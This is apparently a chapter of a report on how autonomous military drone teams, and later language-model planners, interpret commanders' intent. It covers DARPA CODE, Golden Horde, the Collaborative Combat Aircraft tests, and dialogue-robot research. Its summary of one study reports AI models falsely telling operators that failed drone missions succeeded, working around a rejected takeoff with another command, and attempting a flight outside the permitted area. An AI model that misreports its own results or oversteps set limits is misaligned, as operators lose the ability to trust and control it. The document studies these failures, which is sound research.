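Drone1 has received no bid from Drone2. A simple bidding program would leave Drone1 at the ford, because it is already there, and might send the robot on a 72-minute trip to the operator. A better program could infer from the five-minute rule, which Drone2 also follows, that Drone2 is about to deliver the wrong news, and send Drone1 to correct it. Drone1 would arrive at about 05:23, so the operator would be misinformed for about four minutes. Nobody would be watching the ford during that time, but the operator could then send Drone2 there.

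When the vehicles meet, Drone2's old message could still replace Drone1's correct record of the collapse if the software keeps whichever report arrived last. To prevent this, the software has to compare when the observations were made rather than when the messages arrived.

### CODE

DARPA built and flew software of this kind in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program. According to DARPA's *CODE*, most uncrewed aircraft needed a dedicated pilot and sensor operator, supported by analysts. DARPA wanted one person to supervise a group of aircraft. The aircraft would continually assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend team actions, which the supervisor would approve or reject.

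Teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew early tests at China Lake, California. DARPA (2018) reports that the software controlled the direction, altitude, speed and sensors of RQ-23 Tigershark drones. Each team flew two real aircraft with four simulated ones, according to GovCon Wire. They practiced navigating without GPS and changing formation.

A three-week test series at Yuma, Arizona, went further, with up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft operated for long periods without communications or satellite navigation. A human commander gave them objectives, and they divided the work among themselves, searched for targets behind simulated air defenses and responded to ones that appeared unexpectedly. DARPA says the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" after the links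 failed. Intent here seems to mean the objectives and plan that the aircraft already had.

In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigersharks flew with up to 14 simulated aircraft. Raytheon supplied the autonomy software, and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory supplied the network that generated virtual threats. The team made four runs and switched on different targets, threats and countermeasures to test how well the aircraft responded. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind, so the engineers scaled the virtual threats to match.

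DARPA reported that the aircraft accomplished their objectives, but it gave no success rate and did not compare them with aircraft that continued their last programmed mission. That comparison would show how much the collaboration added. The surprises were new targets and threats, which make a plan harder to carry out but don't change its purpose. The bridge team's task, by contrast, is still easy but no longer helps anyone.

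An adviser from the Air Force Research Laboratory described CODE's concept as "play-based tactics", which people could change from one mission to the next. When DARPA's part ended in 2019, the software went to the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which had built a laboratory and a collection of tested algorithms. NAVAIR offered both to the rest of the U.S. military.

### Golden Horde

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tried collaboration among weapons in a program called Golden Horde. Mission planners loaded each weapon with rules of engagement, target priorities and a list of approved plays. The weapons could activate these plays by themselves under set conditions.

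On December 15, 2020, an F-16 released two modified bombs. AFRL reports that the bombs made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their rules ranked other targets above the jammer, and together the bombs identified the two highest-ranked targets. But the new target locations never reached the weapons' navigation systems, so both bombs hit a fail-safe location that the planners had chosen for such a failure.

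The laboratory's commander, Brigadier General Heather Pringle, traced the fault to a flight plan file that could not accept updates from the autonomy processor. The test still met nine of its 13 objectives, Defense News (2021) reported. According to the program, the weapons communicated and applied the priorities correctly, and the failure came after the decision. They would have passed a test of the decision software alone, so testing whether a machine follows intent requires checking where the vehicle ends up as well as what its software decided.

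The fail-safe location worked as intended. When the weapons received no valid update, they went to a place that people had already accepted, roughly as a drone does when it follows a lost-link route.

Engineers fixed the fault and checked the new software in simulations that included the real hardware. According to AFRL's (2021) account of the second flight, on February 19, 2021, four weapons identified a target that appeared during the flight, assigned themselves to several targets and struck at coordinated times. The last flight, on May 25, used six weapons. AFRL (2021) reports that a ground station sent them a new high-priority target while they were in the air. Because this test used a working link to the ground station, it shows that the weapons could accept a change of orders but not that they could manage without the link.

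AFRL had no plan to put the technology into service on that bomb. It canceled flights with a decoy missile and moved to a simulation project called the Colosseum, where engineers could test collaborative software on virtual copies of weapons.

### From Skyborg to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

AFRL's Skyborg program, which ran alongside Golden Horde, aimed to build one autonomy system for many kinds of aircraft. In April 2021 its software flew a Kratos UTAP-22 drone, following navigation commands and staying inside set boundaries. About two months later the software flew the larger General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger.

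The Air Force has applied the idea to Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. It owns a set of standard interfaces called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). These interfaces separate the flight software, which keeps the aircraft stable and within its limits, from the mission autonomy, which decides where to go and what to do. Air Data News explains that this separation should keep the Air Force from depending on a single contractor.

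Two pairings of aircraft and autonomy software were in flight tests by February 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* lists RTX Collins software on General Atomics's YFQ-42 and Shield AI's software on Anduril's YFQ-44. The YFQ-44A then used software from both Shield AI and Anduril in a single flight, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* describes a similar switch on a Northrop Grumman test aircraft, which flew a patrol with Shield AI's software and then went back to Northrop's own.

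These flights are good evidence that the software can move between aircraft. A common interface should also make faults like Golden Horde's easier to find, since engineers can test the connection the same way each time. But a common interface doesn't guarantee that two companies' programs will interpret an order the same way. If a pilot tells an aircraft to defend an area, one program might chase an intruder beyond the boundary and another might turn back. The order to "seize" raised the same problem in the NATO experiments.

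The orders in these tests have become less detailed. During one early mission, the YFQ-42A carried out precise commands from a ground operator for more than four hours, according to Air Force Times. F-22 pilots had meanwhile begun directing the MQ-20, and TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes a first mock mission in October 2025. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports that in a later test, the F-22 pilot had the drone change waypoints, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements.

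In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives" to a YFQ-44A. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the drone's software turned these directives into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Shield AI's software later flew several of the aircraft in formation, and attributes the date, October 26, to the company. The aircraft also carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

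The Navy has tested a similar order. NAVAIR (2026) describes a simulated F/A-18 that directed real BQM-177A drones to defend designated patrol areas. When simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, the drones responded according to their tasking. An order to defend an area leaves more to the software than a list of waypoints does, but it doesn't include the reason for defending the area.

People have kept control of weapon release. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a YFQ-44A firing an AIM-120 missile at a digital target, after earlier tests checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. A U.S. Air Force summary dated July 15, 2026 emphasizes human oversight of the release. On December 1, Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that the YFQ-42A had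 since fired the same type of missile from an internal bay.

The F-22 flights tested whether a drone carries out the directives it receives, while CODE tested what happens when no directives arrive. A larger exercise could test both. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported plans to include the new drones in Emerald Flag, where they could work with many crewed aircraft.

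### How much intent the aircraft carried

People supplied most of what these programs call intent, either before takeoff or over a working link:

| Program | What people supplied | What software chose in flight |
|---|---|---|
| CODE | Objectives, rules of engagement, plays | Who did what, routes, responses to new targets and threats |
| Golden Horde | Target priorities, approved plays, fail-safe location | Which weapon went to which target, and when |
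| CCA, in the F-22 test | Tactical directives from a pilot during the flight | Maneuvers to carry them out |

Golden Horde's weapons had the least freedom. They still followed their priorities when the first plan changed, turning from the jammer to better targets, but only because planners had ranked those targets in advance. CODE gave its aircraft much more choice of method and is the best evidence here that a team of aircraft can find a new plan within limits after losing contact with its operator. None of the published results shows an aircraft concluding that its objective no longer served the commander's purpose.

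A commander may prefer that a weapon carry only a ranked list, because planners can review the list before launch and it would be alarming for a weapon to reconsider its purpose after release. There is a stronger case for giving a camera drone more of the mission's purpose. CODE-style software could probably send a drone to the ford without any new kind of reasoning if its objective were a usable crossing, as in the Linköping team's style of delegation.

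### Working out what the pilot wants

A wingman that can see its leader may not need a message. It can start with a probability for each plan the pilot might be following and update the probabilities as it watches:

```
new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this movement under the plan
```

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the software rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Suppose the link fails and the pilot turns toward home. With invented figures, the calculation might be:

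| Pilot's plan | Before | Chance of this turn | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | 70% | 10% | 23% |
| Abort and go home | 20% | 90% | 60% |
| Meet at the rendezvous point | 10% | 50% | 17% |

One turn leaves a lot of doubt about the pilot's plan, because the pilot may just be flying the next leg of a patrol. Suppose the pilot is still heading home two minutes later, and the probability of this is 5, 90 and 30 percent under the three plans. The probability of an abort then rises to 90 percent, so waiting helps if the wingman has time. The method fails if the pilot's real plan isn't on the list, or if the starting figures don't fit this pilot.

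Pilots may disagree considerably about what to do when an uncrewed aircraft loses contact. Researchers gave seven Swedish experts a reconnaissance mission set in about 2040, in which a fighter pilot loses the link to an uncrewed wingman. All seven would normally try to restore the link first. If that failed, three of the four fighter pilots and a ground operator would continue the mission as long as the wingman seemed to be following its search plan. Two specialists in uncrewed aircraft would abort and have the wingman land or crash in a designated area, to protect people on the ground. The fourth pilot would also abort, and considered destroying the wingman to protect the information it carried.

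The researchers found that the choices reflected different priorities among completing the mission, safety and security, so it's risky to infer one pilot's intent from what pilots usually do. They expect pilots to state those priorities before takeoff, which would give the wingman a more reliable starting point than a general model of pilots. Seven interviews can't establish how common each view is, and people don't always do what they predict.

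The pilot also has to infer what the wingman is doing. The three pilots who would continue the mission planned to follow the wingman on radar and treat any departure from its search plan as a sign that something was wrong. Even a departure for a good reason would look to them like a malfunction. The wingman could reduce the risk of this misunderstanding by choosing only among alternatives that the pilot had heard in the briefing. Fighter pilots already prepare for a lost link by briefing alternatives.

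## Spoken and typed dialogue with military robots before large language models

Pilots can brief alternatives before a flight because they can discuss them and ask questions. Orders in BML, temporal logic and plays go only one way, and someone has to enter them in a special format. Before large language models, researchers also tried to let soldiers speak or type to robots in ordinary English, and to let the robots reply. Dialogue can fill gaps in an order if the robot detects them while the radio still works.

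### From a sentence to an action

A typical system of this period handled each instruction in five steps. Suppose an operator tells a drone, "Keep an eye on the bridge for the convoy."

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into words.
2. A parser turns the words into a representation of their meaning. "Keep an eye on" has to become a single action, observing.
3. Grounding connects the words to things the robot can sense or find on its map. "The bridge" has to become one object with coordinates, which is difficult if there are two bridges.
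4. A dialogue manager decides whether the robot can act on the instruction or needs to ask about it.
5. The robot carries out the instruction or sends its question.

The last three words, "for the convoy," are the hardest to parse because they could mean watching for the convoy's arrival or watching on its behalf. On the first reading, the drone should report trucks; on the second, it should report anything that could stop or harm them, including a collapse. The grammar allows both, so a parser that settles on the first reading loses the purpose of the order.

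The U.S. Army Research Laboratory and its partners based their parsing on Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of concepts and the relations between them. "Turn to the left" and "make a left turn" have the same graph, which is useful when a robot has only one turning behavior. But Bonial, Lukin and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground*, point out that "I will move forward", "I am moving forward" and "I moved forward" also share a graph. An operator needs to know whether the robot is about to move, is moving or has already moved.

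Their extension, Dialogue-AMR, adds what the speaker is doing (commanding, asking or promising, for example), when the action takes place, and whether it is complete or can be completed. It also replaces words such as "turn", "rotate" and "pivot" with one label for each thing the robot can do. In a simplified notation, and with an "observe" action added to the robot's repertoire, the order becomes:

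```
command
  speaker:    Operator
  addressee:  Drone1
  content:    observe
                who:          Drone1
                what:         bridge
                for:          convoy
                time:         after now
                completable:  no
```

The last line records that the order sets no end point for the action. In the laboratory's experiments, the robot could carry out an instruction only if it specified both a clear action and an end point, so "Keep moving forward" led to a question about where to stop. By the same rule, the drone should ask how long to watch the bridge.

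The question is useful, and the operator might answer "until the convoy is across", which tells the drone what the watch is for. But "until six" would also satisfy the rule, and the drone would then have a complete, executable order to film the bridge until 06:00, whatever happened to the bridge.

### People playing the robot

To build such a system, the researchers needed examples of how people talk to robots, but no robot could yet hold such a conversation. They used the Wizard of Oz method, in which people secretly play the machine's part. *Bot Language* (Marge, Bonial and colleagues, 2023) describes the five-year program, which the laboratory ran with the University of Southern California and Carnegie Mellon University.

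A participant directed a small wheeled robot through a house-like building to count doorways, shovels and shoes, and to judge whether anyone had been there recently. To imitate a weak radio link, the researchers provided a live map, text messages from the robot and still photos on request, but no video. The participant could phrase instructions in any way. One hidden experimenter answered the participant and passed simplified instructions to a second, who steered the robot with a joystick. In an earlier trial, one person tried to do both jobs and found it very hard to drive and hold a conversation at once.

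The researchers then automated the conversation in stages:

| Experiment | Participants | Who or what answered them | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | A person typing freely | Real |
| 2 | 10 | A person choosing standard messages with buttons | Real |
| 3 | 63 | A person choosing standard messages with buttons | Simulated |
| 4 | 10 | Software | Simulated |

A person steered the robot in all four experiments, so the program tested automated conversation but not automated driving. The buttons made the exchanges faster, and more instructions succeeded in the same time. In the first experiment, participants mostly gave distances, such as "move forward three feet", but referred to landmarks more often in their second main trial. They may have become more willing to rely on the robot's understanding as they got used to it.

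The recordings became the Situated Corpus of Understanding Transactions (SCOUT), which Lukin, Bonial and colleagues released publicly in *SCOUT* (2024). It contains 278 dialogues with 93 participants, totaling 89,056 utterances and about 310,000 words, along with 5,785 photos and 30 maps. The researchers marked how the utterances in every dialogue relate to one another, for example which question an answer belongs to, but only 569 sentences have Dialogue-AMR annotations.

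In one dialogue, a participant told the robot to continue down the hallway under the overhead light. The robot had moved since its last photo, and the light was no longer in view. The experimenter playing the robot, who was watching live video, took about 45 seconds to reply that there was no overhead light and to offer a new photo. The participant accepted and then gave a better instruction, using a red bucket as the landmark. Drone2's outdated picture of the bridge misled the operator in much the same way, but here the experimenter noticed the mismatch and corrected it with one question.

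### What happened when software took over

The software that replaced the first experimenter compared each new instruction with those in the collected dialogues, picked the closest match and gave the response that went with it. For example, it could match "Okay, Husky, check the path in front of you" to "Scout the path in front".

Gervits, Leuski and colleagues found in *A Classification-Based Approach to Automating Human-Robot Dialogue* that using a classifier to choose responses gave generally high accuracy even with little training data. Trained on the first two experiments and tested on part of the third, the software chose the correct response 61 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the training method. More than half of its wrong responses were still appropriate or nearly right, such as turning the robot by a slightly different amount. If that share held for every training method,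 at least 80 percent of the responses would have kept the conversation on track.

Live speech was harder because the recognizer made many mistakes. In Experiment 4, it had a word error rate of 25 percent and once transcribed "turn right 45 degrees" as "turn right for you to grieve". If errors were independent, only about 8 percent of nine-word orders like the one about the bridge would be transcribed without a mistake. Matching each order to the closest example helps because an order can lose a word or two and still resemble the right example.

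Participants finished their tasks, sometimes by canceling an instruction that had gone wrong. But they used only 320 different words, compared with 661 to 738 in similar-sized groups from the earlier experiments, and the software sent them more than twice as many words as the human experimenters had. Lukin and colleagues suspect that misunderstandings increased and that people stuck to simple phrases they thought would work. With ten participants per group, some of the difference could be due to who took part. Still, it is a reason not to judge such a system only by whether people complete the task, since they may do so by learning to talk the way the machine requires.

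The team built three working systems from this research. ScoutBot let people direct a simulated robot with instructions such as "drive forward 10 feet". MultiBot accepted broader instructions, such as "scout Route Bravo ahead", for a simulated team of air and ground robots. The Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface (JUDI) recognized speech without an internet connection, which made it more practical in the field.

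These systems could confuse the order of actions, because "go to the barrel then take a picture" closely resembles "take a picture then go to the barrel". At the bridge, the same weakness could make a drone leave its post before warning the convoy when the operator wanted the warning first. The systems also had no grounding. The researchers later connected JUDI to an AMR parser and a real Husky ground robot, which could then carry out instructions involving spatial relations. But in 2024, Bonial and colleagues still described a basic kind of clarification as a goal. A robot told to go to the barrel on the right, when the only barrel is on the left, should ask about the mismatch before planning a route.

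Narrower language was easier for systems to process. The TacAir-Soar wingman only had to understand short, standard directions from its human leader. Researchers later built a robotic forklift that took a constrained set of spoken commands about a limited range of objects. A small vocabulary makes recognition and parsing more reliable, but it is unlikely to cover an order such as "the deck has fallen in, find them another way over."

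### Robots that say no

A robot can understand an instruction perfectly and still have a good reason not to follow it. Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University worked on this with DIARC, a robot architecture that connects language to the robot's beliefs and goals. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions for accepting an instruction:

- The robot knows how to do it.
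- It is physically able to do it.
- Its other goals and the timing allow it.
- The speaker's role obliges the robot to obey.
- The action violates no norm, such as a rule against causing harm.

For the last two conditions, DIARC uses a logical rule:

```
obliged to do X  and  not permitted to refuse X  →  adopt X as a goal
```

In their example, a supervisor's instruction creates an obligation, but the robot may refuse if the action could harm anyone, including itself. They demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot at the edge of a raised surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and said so. The person repeated the command, and the robot objected that it was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The promise counted as an exception to the rule that stepping off would cause harm, and the robot walked forward the next time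 it was told to.

An explanation lets the operator correct the actual problem. If a ground robot explains that it won't enter a ford because the water is too deep, the operator can look for a shallower spot instead of wondering whether the radio has failed. But a robot that changes its decision because of a promise must identify who is making it. DIARC's check of the speaker's role is only as reliable as its identification of the speaker, so it made sense for the TacAir-Soar wingman to request an authentication code.

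The Tufts researchers also worked on indirect requests. "Could you check the ford?" is literally a question about ability, so a robot that takes it literally might answer "yes" and stay where it is. *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions* presents methods for inferring what the speaker wants and for asking when that is unclear, and reports running them on a mobile robot.

The researchers demonstrated the refusals in a few prepared situations and had written some of the explanations by hand. Briggs and Scheutz called for more systematic tests. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues later argued that robots must be able to reject commands that could harm people. In the bridge example, the instruction is harmless but useless. A drone told to film the collapsed bridge knows how to film, is able to, has the time, owes the operator obedience and would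 hurt nobody, so it meets all five conditions and should answer "Okay." To object, it would need to know why the operator wanted the bridge watched.

### How much intent the systems handled

Eric Holder of the Army Research Laboratory proposed a scale for such differences. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, ranks seven types of behavior mainly by how much interpretation and unstated knowledge they require. Applied to the bridge, they might look like this:

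| Type | Example | What the robot has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | "Go to the bridge and film it" | The exact route |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | "Watch from behind that truck" | Which truck, and behind it from whose viewpoint |
| 3. Performance condition | "Get there without being seen" | What hides it, and from whom |
| 4. Determine tasking | "Check the route for the convoy" | What to inspect, and what counts as a threat |
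| 5. Adaptation from the goal | The bridge collapses | That the task has to change, and to what |
| 6. Several people | The operator and the convoy's leader disagree | Whose instruction takes priority |
| 7. No consistent human input | "Keep a crossing usable this week" | Which tasks to do at all |

Type 6 is a separate difficulty that can arise with any of the other types. Holder argues that only types 4 and above really test intent, because in the lower types the robot knows what to do and chooses only how to do it.

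By this standard, most of the dialogue systems barely handled intent. The software in Experiment 4 handled type 1 and could ask about some type 2 references, but a person at the joystick matched the words to the building. MultiBot's "scout Route Bravo" command resembles type 4, although it relied on tactical behaviors developers had already built, and it ran in simulation. DIARC's robot could reject a type 1 command for a good reason but didn't propose a better action. CODE's aircraft did part of type 5 without dialogue by responding to unexpected targets and threats.

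The bridge team needs type 5, and some of type 7 once the radio fails. For type 5, Holder expects a robot to need the planned mission, its end state, a ranking of tasks, and ways to recognize that the plan has failed. Type 7 also requires a model of risks and rewards. People have to supply most of this information, and Holder warns that preparing it could take so much work that the robot is no longer worth using.

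In an experiment that Holder reviews, people interpreted a commander's intent more consistently, and adapted better, when the statement gave priorities such as risk and cost than when it named preferred courses of action. So if a drone has time for only one more question before it loses contact, it should probably ask the operator whether a late convoy is better than a risky crossing, and plan the route itself.

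### What carried over to language models

Language models have removed much of the need to collect examples of every phrase, which was the main weakness of the matching approach, but designers kept other parts of the older systems. In several designs that Bonial and colleagues review, a language model translates free speech into a limited set of actions the robot can perform, and a conventional planner works out how to execute them. Another design measures the model's uncertainty and has the robot ask for help when it is too high, so a number now guides a decision that the dialogue manager used to make.

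SCOUT remains useful as training and test data because it records how people speak to a machine, which differs from how they speak to one another. Researchers have used it to train a neural network that identifies how utterances in a dialogue relate. But its participants were counting doorways and shoes in a building that stayed the same, so it is better suited to teaching a robot to ask "which doorway?" than to recognize that a task no longer has a purpose.

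## How language models turn plain-language intent into vehicle tasks

Large language models have two advantages over earlier dialogue systems. They need no hand-built vocabulary or sample phrases, so they can usually interpret an order such as "the deck has fallen in, find them another way over". They also have background knowledge from their training text. Operators don't have to specify that trucks can't drive over a collapsed bridge, or that drivers heading for one would want a warning. Formal notations omit such expectations, so a model could supply some of the intent that an order leaves implicit.

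A vehicle can't execute prose, though, so engineers put other software around the model to give it information and check its output.

### From an order to a set of tasks

Most published systems go through roughly the same steps, which would work like this at the bridge:

1. Software writes a prompt containing the order, a map, the vehicles' positions and abilities, the actions they can perform and the limits they must respect. The map shows the bridge, the roads and both banks, but not the ford, which nobody has found yet.
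2. The model interprets the order. It should attach 06:00 to the crossing, and apply the ban on the north bank to the vehicles but not to the convoy.
3. It breaks the mission into tasks, such as filming the deck, watching the approach road and waiting at the southern end of the bridge.
4. The model or a conventional algorithm assigns each task to a vehicle.
5. The model writes the result as structured data, program code or a behavior tree.
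6. A checking program rejects any output that has the wrong format, names an unknown place or breaks a limit.
7. The vehicles carry out the tasks and report back.
8. If a report changes the situation, the software prompts the model again.

In JSON, a common text format for structured data, the result might be:

```
{"purpose":   "Convoy1 crosses safely by 06:00",
 "tasks": [
   {"vehicle": "Drone1", "action": "watch", "place": "Bridge1"},
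   {"vehicle": "Drone2", "action": "watch", "place": "South_Road"},
   {"vehicle": "Robot1", "action": "wait",  "place": "Bridge1_South"}],
 "forbidden": ["North_Bank"]}
```

Some systems have no field for the task's purpose. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical "intention" file with fields for task type, target, priority, constraints and area. A planner that receives only this file can't tell why the operator wanted the task done, even if the operator explained the reason to the language model.

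### The replan after the collapse

Suppose Drone1 films the collapse at 05:12, two minutes after the radio failed. If the model runs in a data center, the vehicles can't reach it and will carry on with their old tasks. If it runs on one of the vehicles, the software can add two lines to the prompt:

```
05:10  Operator: no contact
05:12  Bridge1: collapsed, seen by Drone1
```

A capable model could work out from the purpose and these two facts that the convoy needs another crossing and a warning. It might send Drone1 to search the south bank and Drone2 to find the operator, and leave the robot at the bridge to stop the trucks. Once Drone1 reports the ford, the software adds it to the map and prompts the model again, and the model can assign a drone to watch the ford. With a plan library or a decision matrix, somebody would have had to write each response before the mission.

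In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) return rejected output to the model with the reason and allow a fixed number of new attempts. A check like theirs, with the river boundary added, would reject a plan to inspect the ford's exit from the north bank. But it would accept a plan to keep filming the rubble, because the action is permitted and the place is on the map. Whether the new plan serves the purpose depends on the model.

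### Three ways to divide the work

Designers differ in how much of this process they leave to the model:

| The model's role | Flexibility | Delay | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser: translates an order for conventional software | Low, because the format limits what an operator can ask for | One wait per order | High, once somebody has checked the translation |
| Planner: chooses actions by calling functions | High, because it can combine functions in ways nobody programmed | A wait at every step | Lower, because the same order can produce different flights |
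| Continuing commander: revises the team's tasks as events occur | Highest, because it can replace tasks that no longer help | A wait at every replan, while the vehicles carry on with old tasks | Lowest, because the operator can't review later plans in advance |

### The model as a parser

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi et al., 2026) describes using a small local model to turn spoken commands into JSON. The model had to assign each command one of 13 "intents", such as inspect, land or abort, and identify the drone or team it was for. An intent here is only a type of command, so a system can identify it correctly without any information about the commander's purpose.

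The researchers ran 10,000 synthetic commands through the system in 11 accents. With a step that corrected sound-alike errors such as "drone too", the system got both the command and the drone right 70.5 percent of the time in clean audio and 62.9 percent in noise. Their measure of catastrophic failures, in which the system wrongly executes a critical command such as abort, was 7.4 percent in clean audio and 15.3 percent in noise. They had aimed for close to zero. The test was deliberately harsh, and some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to follow. But some errors came from ambiguous commands such as "Stop what you are doing", which could mean suspend, which makes a drone hover, or abort, which sends it home or makes it land. Similarly, *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) reports that its parser made errors mainly when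 instructions were underspecified.

A behavior tree is a richer format. It is a tree of conditions and actions that a robot re-evaluates repeatedly to choose what to do. One for the bridge might be:

```
try in order:
    if the bridge is usable:   watch the bridge
    if a ford is known:        watch the ford
    otherwise:                 search the south bank
```

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses language models to write such trees from spoken or typed commands. The prompt lists every permitted action and condition, and a conventional program rejects any tree that contains anything else. The study compared 11 open models, compressed to run on modest hardware, and tested the best of them on 50 commands kept out of training.

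Without an example in the prompt, none of the Falcon3 model's trees passed the check. After the researchers trained it further on 2,063 synthetic pairs of commands and trees, 72 percent passed. With two examples in the prompt, the pass rate was 94 percent before the extra training and 98 percent after it, so the training mattered most when the prompt had no examples. Translating speech into English took another four to five seconds per command.

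Passing the check means only that a tree has the right format and uses permitted parts, so a tree that watched the bridge no matter what happened would also pass. Majeed and Majid also measured how closely the trees resembled reference trees, but not how often simulated robots did what the speaker wanted.

Ji and colleagues went further and had the model write a complete program for three simulated drones, which had to map a disaster area, search it for survivors and relay messages. Ten operators each used four methods in ten scenes, for a total of 400 trials:

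| Method | Missions completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 1,295 s |
| Language model alone | 11% | 393 s |
| Model with examples and rescue knowledge | 62% | 387 s |
| The same, with the operator reviewing the plan | 94% | 463 s |

The examples and rescue knowledge made the biggest difference. In 19 percent of trials without review, a drone hit a zone of strong wind that appeared after the mission began, which accounted for half of the failures. An operator who received a weather alert could tell the model to avoid part of the map, so a person provided much of the adaptation. The time saving is less impressive than it looks because few rescue teams would write Python during an emergency.

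### The model as a planner

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator write one sentence, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire." A language model chooses places to inspect on an aerial map, and fixed software divides them among up to five drones. In an earlier version, the language model wrote the code for dividing up the routes, and one model changed the scale of the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. The researchers then replaced the model-written code with fixed software.

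The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions. Planning, simulation and image analysis took a median of 135 to 180 seconds, depending on the model. In five of the 11 failures, the model placed no stop near the incident, and in the other six, a drone flew over it but the image software missed it. Operators would also have faced false alarms. A typical mission returned 37 images, and in the wildfire scenario a median of only 57 percent of the images showed the fire.

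Other systems let the model control each step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets developers describe a program's functions once, so that any compatible AI application can call them. Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, used it to connect six models to ten simulated drones, which they described with web standards as the "Web-of-Drones". They ran each mission ten times per model. These are the results for the four models that did best overall:

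| Model | Cover an area, with a planning function | Form a star | Read sensors and decide whether to irrigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 60% | 40% |

GPT-5.2 often got its drones to the right places in the coverage mission but failed to land and disarm all of them. In the irrigation mission, it collected every reading in 90 percent of runs but correctly decided whether to irrigate in only 40 percent, although the rule was just to irrigate if the average humidity was low or the average temperature was high. Irrigation was necessary about half the time, so random guessing would have done about as well. Newer models would probably do better, but a model keeping track of ten drones can evidently miss simple parts of a mission.

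The most thorough test is by Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. They used MCP to give models access to 98 drone-control functions, including takeoff, navigation and uploading a flight plan. Eleven models attempted short missions five times each in simulation, with two kinds of autopilot software. Eight models completed at least 90 percent of the six ordinary missions on one autopilot, and seven did on the other. Models typically took 0.6 to 3 seconds to choose each action.

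The failures often involved timing. Only 26 of 110 flights ordered to hover for about ten seconds came within two seconds of that time, because a model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another call. Three of nine trials of a longer survey succeeded with a model supervising. In a separate test without a language model, the drone's server held the flight plan, and a simulated aircraft completed a 38-minute mission even though its controlling program was gone for four minutes. So a team at the bridge should leave the 06:00 deadline to ordinary software.

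The models' reports were also unreliable. Across all experiments, 123 of 1,037 scored trials failed, and in 62 of those the model told the operator it had succeeded. In 30 of the 62, it was repeating a false message from the researchers' server. An operator who regained contact at 05:30 would need to see the drone's pictures as well as the model's summary.

Limits enforced outside the model worked much better. In 110 trials, the order was to fly 50 km away, far outside the permitted area. The models declined in 48 trials, and the server blocked the attempt in the other 62.

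Ramos Silva and Burke also flew three real quadcopters in net cages with a safety pilot. In one mission, the model had to choose a random direction, move the drone one meter and land. Models from five providers each completed the mission on two aircraft, but the ten combinations took 20 attempts. During one flight, the aircraft was already armed and rejected a takeoff command, so the model found another command that made it climb. These flights show that a model can direct a real autopilot and work around a small fault, but moving one meter in a cage is much simpler than operating for an hour at a river.

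### The model as a continuing commander

Mendoza and colleagues designed their system for missions with no natural end. In a simulated city of 100 regions, fires spread while robots search for moving groups of people and escort them to safety. The software prompts the language model again when a robot fails at a task, when something relevant changes on the map, or when all the tasks are finished. The model writes new tasks, and an optimization program assigns them to ground robots to minimize the total time. The model can also hand control of some drones to a conventional search program that runs without further instructions.

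Each prompt describes only the current situation and how old the observations are, so prompts don't get longer as the mission goes on. Including the age would help with Drone2's outdated picture of the bridge. The system rescued 98 percent of civilians, compared with 89 percent for the best alternative, and used a sixth as much text.

This comes close to what the bridge team needs, because the model keeps the purpose (getting people to safety) and replaces the tasks. But the user has to specify in advance which kinds of objects matter and which events should trigger a new prompt. If nobody had listed bridges, a drone could film the rubble without triggering one, and the model would receive no information about the collapse until a robot failed or every task was done.

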